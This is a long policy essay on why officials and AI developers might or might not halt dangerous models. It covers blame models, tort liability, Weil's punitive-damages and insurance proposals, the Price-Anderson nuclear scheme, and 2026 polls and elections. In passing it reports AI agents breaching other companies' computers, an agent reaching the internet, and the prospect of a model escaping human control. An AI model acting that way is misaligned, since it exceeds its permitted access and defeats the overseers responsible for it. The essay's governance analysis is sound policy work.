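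An official's wish to live also protects people only from dangers the official believes in. Suppose the true risk is 10% but the official thinks it is 0.1%. Even with r at 1, the official will let the system run, because 0.1% is below the threshold of 0.9%. At Trinity, Groves and the physicists watched from roughly six to twenty miles away and would have been among the first to die, but they went ahead because they trusted the calculation.

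Belief can also change r. If American physicists had found that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air, they could have shown the proof to Soviet physicists, who had just as much reason to avoid igniting it. A halt would then have removed nearly all the risk. AI developers have no such proof to show each other. Each can believe that its own system is safe and its rival's is not, so fear of death may even encourage them to race.

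Self-preservation is also a poor substitute for concern about others. An official with a threshold of 0.9% would accept a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. If half of such catastrophes killed all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected deaths would be 32 million. Test pilots and mountaineers risk their own lives for a career or an adventure, but an executive who does the same with an AI system also risks everyone else's. Some officials may also expect the danger to arrive only after they have retired or died.

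### Most AI disasters would leave survivors

Officials mostly discuss smaller disasters. Bessent worried about attacks on banks, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers incidents far short of extinction. If 95% of the catastrophes an official has in mind would leave survivors, the chance that nobody would be left to punish the official raises the threshold only from 22.5% to 23.7%, even if the official ignores the risk of dying. Sharing the blame for inaction has a far greater effect.

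AI is more like the atomic bomb than the colliders because it can cause smaller accidents, which leave people who can demand that somebody stop. A strangelet would have destroyed the Earth or done nothing, so RHIC could not have caused a smaller accident as a warning. The bomb was certain to spread radioactive dust, whether or not it ignited the atmosphere, and AI systems have already broken into other companies' computers.

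But a response to a small accident may not address the larger danger. Waiting for the storms to pass at Trinity lowered the chance of radioactive dust falling on nearby towns but did not change the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Similarly, a developer can fix the flaw that let an agent reach the internet and still not know whether a more capable model would try to escape human control. Fear of blame for survivable accidents makes extinction less likely only if the precautions it prompts also work against the larger danger.

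Survivors may also be unable to make the responsible company pay. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance. Most of the victims' losses would then go unpaid, even though the courts would still exist.

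## Proposals to make developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance

A company that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause has little financial reason to prevent it. Some lawyers and economists therefore want developers to pay for catastrophic risks in advance, while companies still have the money and courts can still collect it.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the penalty for the harm it causes, or if the penalty cannot reach it. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, so a $100,000 accident is no worse for them than a $30,000 one. They will therefore do things that are too dangerous and take too little care.

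In Shavell's model, a company takes precautions that cost x, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm L. The best choice for society minimises

x + p(x) × L

But a company with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y. If it must pay for every accident it causes, and cares only about its average returns, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50 million to society, but a company with $500 million in assets would save only $2.5 million in expected payments, so it won't take the precaution.

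Shavell showed that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. In this example, the $4 million precaution would free the company from a 1% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a court can apply such a rule only if it knows what a careful company would have done, and nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe.

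Human extinction is the extreme case, since a company's expected payment for causing it is zero, however rich the company is.

### Weil's proposal

Weil is an American law professor who works on tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs other than broken contracts. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that when an AI system causes harm that courts can compensate, its developer should also pay for the much greater harm it risked.

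The proposal starts with strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness. In Filan's (2024) podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explained that under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether a company should have built a model at all. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil thinks they could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way.

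Courts would then add punitive damages on top of compensation. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. A system that does this might have done something far worse. The jury would therefore estimate the risk of an uninsurable disaster that a reasonable developer would have foreseen when releasing the system, and the developer would pay for that risk too.

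Developers would also have to buy liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced model, and more dangerous models would require more coverage. Weil wants legislators to announce these rules before the first accident, because courts can only make rules as cases reach them. Some of the punitive damages could go to a fund for AI safety.

Weil set out the calculation in a post called *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff would receive punitive damages of

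S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters for which the company could never pay. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the expected total of all losses that courts could make the company pay for. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the risk of disaster. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected loss would also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all losses included in CT.

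### A one-in-a-million risk of extinction

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value that American regulators use. The expected loss, leaving out future generations, is

8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

Weil described to Filan a company that takes a risk of this size for a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, so the bet is good for the company even though it is bad for the world.

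Suppose a court can make the company pay damages only after a warning incident that people survive. If the chance of such an incident is q, the damages must be $80 billion divided by q for the company's expected payment to match the risk. The last column of the table assumes the company is worth $1 trillion and can pay no more than that.

| Chance of a warning incident | Damages needed | Company's expected payment |
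|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1 billion |

No company could pay $80 trillion, about two thirds of the world's annual economic output. If the chance of a warning incident is below 8%, the company in the example cannot pay in full, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

Weil's post is inconsistent about whether to divide by q. It defines CT as expected harm, which leads to the figures in the table. But it also treats estimating CT as working out how much harm the system has actually done. In that case, the victims of an incident would share $80 billion. With a 10% chance of an incident, the company would expect to pay only $8 billion, a tenth of the risk it had created.

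### When no small disaster comes first

The scheme works well only if a dangerous model is likely to cause a recognisable, survivable incident before a catastrophe. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that his framework would not work very well if developers expected such incidents to be rare. The scheme can still work if no incident happens, as long as developers expect incidents and take care to avoid them.

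But a developer might prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula discourages this as long as the company can pay, because halving the chance of an incident doubles the damages. Once the damages exceed what the company is worth, further reductions in the chance of an incident lower its expected payment. In the table, a company that cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 1%, without reducing the risk of extinction, would lower its expected payment from $80 billion to $10 billion.

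Somebody must also be willing to sue, and a victim that wants to stay on good terms with a developer may never do so. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face resembled the near misses Weil describes, but Hugging Face's chief executive was grateful to OpenAI. California did sue, though the fines it is seeking do not depend on what the agents might have done.

### Whether anyone can put a price on the risk

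A jury would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously about the chance of extinction. If it chose one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the damages in the second row of the table would rise from $800 billion to $8 trillion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs, but Weil told Filan that he found the formula fairly arbitrary.

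Weil thinks that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This reasoning holds when developers can afford the damages that juries award. Suppose the correct award is $800 billion, and half of juries award $1.6 trillion while the rest award nothing. The average award is correct, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay only $1 trillion of the larger award, so it would expect to pay $500 billion instead of $800 billion.

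Weil's other reply is stronger. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. A regulator must also know which precautions would reduce the risk, whereas liability leaves developers, who know more, to work that out.

American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme themselves. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Weil pointed out that Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued long ago for using punitive damages to make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, and that courts did not follow their advice. He thinks legislation is more likely, though it could face a constitutional challenge.

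Insurers would have even more trouble with such sums. Weil said that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Some American states also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages. An insurer would never have to pay a claim after human extinction, so its premiums would reflect that risk only if it could be liable for the punitive damages Weil proposes after a smaller incident.

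Weil sees an advantage in making developers persuade a cautious insurer, because some developers' leaders may not believe in the danger. A developer could not release a model that no insurer would cover. That could stop a reckless company, but it could also stop a useful model because insurers don't understand it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements may exclude people with few assets from activities they ought to pursue.

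Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful. In his 1986 article, Shavell described a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If its insurer cannot tell how well it trains its staff, the utility may spend less on training than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at risk. An AI insurer would therefore need to see a developer's safety tests and incident records. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers to act partly as regulators but does not think they can fully replace government regulators.

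### The nuclear industry's shared insurance

Congress created such a system for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the act's three layers of coverage. Traditional insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The scheme has earned the government a modest profit, though no American accident has been large enough to reach the government's layer.

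If each death is valued at $10 million, the two private layers would cover about 1,350 deaths. The industry pays nothing towards harm beyond that, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent accidents that would exceed the limit. The act also helped the nuclear industry grow by giving investors and insurers confidence. A government worried that AI developers are moving too fast may not want to help their industry grow in the same way.

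Making the industry share liability is more promising. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI developers collectively cover damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying more. Each developer would have a financial reason to worry about its rivals' models. It might report a dangerous one to the government, and it would gain more from an agreement to slow down together. But the proposal suggests estimating riskiness partly from computing power and AI revenue, which reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. A large developer could therefore improve its safety without paying much less.

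AI insurers would also have to define what they insure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which AI incidents would be eligible for cover. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident could cause similar disputes.

### Fees and fines before any harm

Police fine drivers for speeding without waiting for a crash. A similar penalty for creating a catastrophic risk would not depend on warning incidents, and the government would collect it before any catastrophe. For the one-in-a-million risk in the example, the right charge would be $80 billion whether the chance of a warning incident was 10% or zero.

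Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for risks that private insurers cannot cover. The fees would go back to the industry to fund research into reducing those risks. Trout objects to Weil's scheme partly because courts may struggle to find smaller harms related to the uninsurable risks.

The fees would still depend on someone's estimate of the risk. The government charged nuclear plants a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. This fee was easy to calculate, but a well-run plant paid as much as a careless one of the same size. Similarly, a fee based on an AI model's computing power could discourage companies from building large models, but it would give them no reason to make those models safer.

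Weil told Filan that he generally likes such taxes and had campaigned for one on carbon emissions. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size may pose very different risks. He prefers to wait for an incident before charging developers because it reveals more about the system. If a danger gives no warning, though, waiting would mean never charging the developer, so a crude fee in advance would be better.

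### Laws and draft bills in late 2026

New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws penalize developers for breaking specific rules. The penalties are not based on a model's expected harm, so a developer that follows the rules owes nothing for the risk that remains.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a similar approach. It would fine large developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking rules on safety plans and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The fines would apply whether or not anyone was harmed. But a company that broke one rule for a year would owe at most $365 million, less than 0.5% of the $80 billion in the example.

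The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. Depending on the final wording, this might prevent a state from adopting Weil's rules for training. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors is a Democrat.

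Politicians also disagree about whether developers should have a liability shield, which would protect them from legal claims over harm their systems do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed one in September 2026, and Blaze Media reports that he did not want AI companies to have the protections given to banks or the car industry. He did not specify what the shield would cover. Its scope matters because shielding every developer would remove most of the financial reason to be careful, while shielding only those that met a demanding safety standard could work like Shavell's negligence rule and give developers a strong reason to meet it.

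Some proposals in Congress would make developers more liable. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would let victims sue developers for negligence and under strict liability, and would make contracts that waive those rights unenforceable (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws. Unlike Weil's proposal, none of these would charge a developer for the extinction risk it had created.

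### Anthropic's warning to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing, published on 26 October 2026, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long lists of risks are normal in these filings, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* notes that few companies, if any, have told investors that their product might cause human extinction.

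Anthropic also wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This supports the objection that compulsory insurance could not cover the worst harms. A company that wants to avoid an insurance requirement has a reason to say this, but it also has to avoid misleading investors.

Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, but its revenue in 2025 was only about $4.6 billion and it made an operating loss of $8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue has grown very fast, but most of the valuation still depends on hopes of future profit. A disaster that led to $800 billion in damages would probably destroy much of that value before a court could collect anything.

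### What a halt would cost the person who orders it

In the model of expected blame, damages after an accident make it more expensive for a company to leave a dangerous model running, but they don't make it cheaper to halt a harmless one. The executive responsible may feel little of the extra pressure, because the company pays the damages, perhaps years after the executive has left.

Premiums and annual fees help more because a company pays them while the model is running. If a developer owes $2 billion a year for a risky model, an executive who halts it can show the board a saving of $2 billion. The total blame for a needless halt, H, should then fall. An insurer's refusal to cover the model helps even more, because the executive can say that the company had no legal way to continue. This moves much of the blame to the insurer and lowers the executive's share, h.

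Ministers pay neither damages nor premiums, and American law protects the government from most claims over its policy decisions. If the government charged developers fees to insure the largest losses, officials would have a budgetary reason to worry about a dangerous model. But halting the model would also end the fees, and a finance ministry that relied on them might resist. Spending the fees on safety research, as Trout proposes, would make that resistance less likely.

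Selling shares to the public could make a halt harder, because investors can react within minutes. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it must keep releasing them to remain at the frontier. The company's warnings about danger could protect an executive who halts a model, since investors who read them before buying shares could hardly claim to be surprised. If the executive left the model running and it caused a disaster, lawyers for any survivors could use the same warnings to show that the company had known of the danger.

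## Voters, polls and the 2026 midterm elections

Lawsuits and insurance premiums put pressure on companies, but many of the politicians who could restrain AI answer to voters, who can punish them for taking a risk before anything goes wrong. If voters did so reliably, it would matter much less that human extinction would leave nobody to assign blame. Research on floods and hurricanes suggests that voters seldom think this far ahead. In 2026, however, Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and they voted out politicians who had backed the industry's data centres.

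### Why prevention wins few votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings. When a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote.

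Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for past projects, so the next project might save less. The federal government still spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Officials at the federal disaster agency told them that one reason was the criticism after the California earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which had concentrated on the government's failures to help victims afterwards. That blame had pushed officials towards relief rather than preparedness.

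The explanation that fitted best for why voters rewarded relief but not preparedness was that relief often comes as a cheque. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Another possible explanation is that the benefits of preparedness arrive after the president who funded it has left office, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either. The largest projects also won none.

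Halting an AI model gives nobody money and, unlike building a flood defence, takes something away from people. Voters in the study neither rewarded preparedness nor clearly punished it.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that officials can neglect prevention even if voters are fully rational. In their mathematical model, voters do not know what motivates politicians. Voters are certain that the politicians in office spend too little on preventing disasters, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

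Voters may distrust a preventive measure when they cannot tell why officials ordered it. If a governor orders an expensive flood wall, for example, voters may not know whether she expects a flood or owes the builder a favour. The order against Fable 5 raised the same kind of doubt about officials' motives.

A later study, Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), reports that voters opposed such spending because they lacked information, not because they had never experienced a disaster. If the same is true of AI, people could support precautions without first living through a catastrophe. But informing them would be harder, because nobody can produce a risk map for a frontier model like the flood maps that households can consult.

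### What the polls asked

By September 2026, the summer's incidents and warnings from AI researchers had made the danger much better known. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, Cumhuriyet's Turkish report on the poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits.

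Klaassen and Frazier rounded the 48% up to half when they wrote about kill switches. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) also reports that 22% did not know, and that Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, so the idea had some support in both parties.

The first answer combined two opinions, because someone could think AI was good enough without worrying much about its risks. The poll also seems to have offered no middle option. Other pollsters gave people different choices. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. A Reuters/Ipsos survey, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. An AP-NORC survey, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026),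 asked about the current speed.

| Poll | Who answered | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 2,064 adults online, 13–15 September | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults online, over four days to 20 September | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide, published 30 September | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
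| AP-NORC | Adults nationwide, published in October | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only 30% of people wanted to stop AI development when they could choose to slow it instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. An official who halts a model may therefore have fewer supporters than the Politico poll suggests. Milder measures are politically safer, since 86% of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

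People also give up nothing by answering these questions. Someone can support a pause in general and still be furious when a model they use at work disappears. Pollsters would learn more by asking users whether they would give up a particular model for six months, and whether they would vote against an official who took it away.

People who worry about AI do not necessarily vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, while 25% thought it likely but did not name AI. The poll predates the shutdown of Fable 5 and the breach of Hugging Face, so AI may have mattered more to voters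 by November.

### The president's refusal to slow down

President Trump opposed slowing AI development before the election, arguing that China would gain an advantage. The Blaze reports that he also rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban artificial superintelligence, because he thought America should lead the AI race. According to Cumhuriyet, he spoke of a sick conspiracy around the idea that AI was getting out of control.

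His administration preferred voluntary promises, such as companies' commitments about the power supply and infrastructure costs of their data centres (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The White House accord at the end of September was also voluntary.

Trump's actions were less consistent than his statements. In June his commerce secretary had issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. So a president can refuse to slow a whole industry and still let officials halt one company's product.

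In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Of all the poll results, this is the closest to evidence that people blame a named official before a catastrophe. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". But people may also have disapproved because they feared for their jobs or disliked Trump in general. Few thought either party would handle AI better, so their disapproval did not necessarily help his opponents.

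### What voters did in November

Trump's Republican Party lost badly in the midterms on 3 November. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits that figure into 23% who chose "crucial" and 33% who chose "major". In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

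Some voters could vote directly on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Some would ban data centres or pause construction, while others would limit their energy use or require voters' approval. A few only advised officials to act. According to that count, the industry won only one contest, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted.

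Several prominent Republicans lost after opponents attacked them over data centres. The head of an environmental group said Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had voted for tax breaks for the companies that build data centres. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the centre of AI development. As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and went on to win the election.

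Abbott's case shows that voters can change an official's policy before any disaster, because officials anticipate elections. It also shows why an official might not change course late, since voters may treat the reversal as a trick and the official's former allies in the industry lose confidence too. A politician who expects to have to restrain AI eventually may be better off starting before the campaign begins.

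### How much of the vote was about dangerous AI

The NBC result is weak evidence that voters punished anyone for risking a catastrophe. It combines AI with data centres, so someone who called them a major factor may have been thinking of electricity bills. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as higher concerns. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

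CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in the network's exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For many of them, party loyalty or another issue outweighed data centres, and either could just as easily outweigh fear of a frontier model.

Aidan Yao, an analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute, thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. That is hard to accept given how voters ranked their concerns, although AI may have decided some close races.

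The local measures were even less about catastrophe. Landes argues that voters were mostly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and that a town rejecting a data centre is not taking a position on AI research. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also treats fear of AI and opposition to data centres as distinct kinds of hostility to the industry.

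These votes fit Healy and Malhotra's findings quite well. A data centre may raise a household's electricity bill next year, much as a relief cheque helps a particular family now, whereas everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of extinction and nobody notices it. The ballot measures show that people will vote against AI companies to avoid a cost they expect to pay themselves, but they give little evidence of whether people would do so to avoid a remote disaster.

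Blocking data centres could still slow frontier AI, because developers need them for training. But analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal thought projects might move to other states. If they do, most of the risk will remain.

Some winning candidates campaigned on AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause in AI development, though his campaign focused mainly on local data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat there, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their victories show that a candidate can support a halt and win, but not that their opponents lost because they tolerated the danger.

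### The question pollsters have not asked

No pollster appears to have asked Americans whom they would hold responsible for an AI disaster, or for a costly shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary. Without such a poll, nobody can say whether voters would blame an official more for allowing the disaster than for ordering the shutdown.

The closest substitute is a question about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28% preferred the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. After a disaster, each of these parties could claim that most voters had expected someone else to act.

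That excuse might not work, because people who want the industry to regulate itself could still blame the president if hackers used a frontier model to empty their bank accounts. A pollster could test this by describing such a case to some respondents and a needless shutdown to others, then asking both groups whom they blamed and how it would affect their vote. The model of expected blame has so far used invented values for a and h, the official's shares of the blame, and the answers would give rough estimates of both.

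### Adding voters to the model

Blame in advance changes the model in a simple way. Let E be the blame an official expects from voters for leaving a system running, even if nothing goes wrong, and suppose that a halt avoids it. Halting then carries less expected blame when

p × s × a × C + E > (1 − v) × h × H

In the earlier invented case, many people share the blame for inaction and half of catastrophes leave survivors. The right side is then 4.5, and the first term on the left is 10 × p.

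| Blame from voters in advance (E) | Halting pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 5% |
| More than 4.5 | Any risk |

The survival term s does not affect E, so an official will still halt if E is above 4.5, even when s is zero. In principle, then, voters can give officials a reason to halt before a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to blame them.

In practice, E depends on how dangerous voters believe a system is rather than on the actual danger. An official who fears voters might halt a harmless model that has had frightening publicity and ignore a dangerous one still inside a company's laboratory. In June, voters could not have punished anyone over OpenAI's agents, because the public had not yet heard what the agents were doing. Mandatory incident reports would help only if the public could read them.

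### Which officials voters can reach

Voters influence state and local politicians most directly. Governors and county boards can refuse permits for data centres, and the November results give them good reason to consider it, but most of them cannot stop a model. That would change in California if legislators adopted the proposed shutdown power, since voters elect the governor. Voters also elect the attorneys general in most states, and California's has already sued OpenAI.

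The president can do much more, but the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. In November, voters could only judge him indirectly, by voting for or against Republican candidates for other offices. He may care about his party and his reputation, so the elections still put some pressure on him, but less than a first-term president would feel from the prospect of losing his own job.

The secretaries of commerce and homeland security do not face voters. They answer to the president and, less directly, to Congress, which can summon them to explain a decision before any catastrophe occurs. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have promised oversight of AI companies and of the White House's ties to the industry.

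Even this scrutiny could be split among several committees. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined to rule out a single committee on AI. Semafor later reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

Like appointed officials, chief executives don't face voters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but that distrust has no effect on an executive until customers leave or legislators act. Politicians seeking re-election can be blamed in advance, which could replace some of the blame that no one would survive to assign after a catastrophe, if voters already know about the danger and care enough to vote on it. Appointed officials and executives can halt a model most quickly, but they will feel this pressure only if those politicians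 are willing to pass it on.
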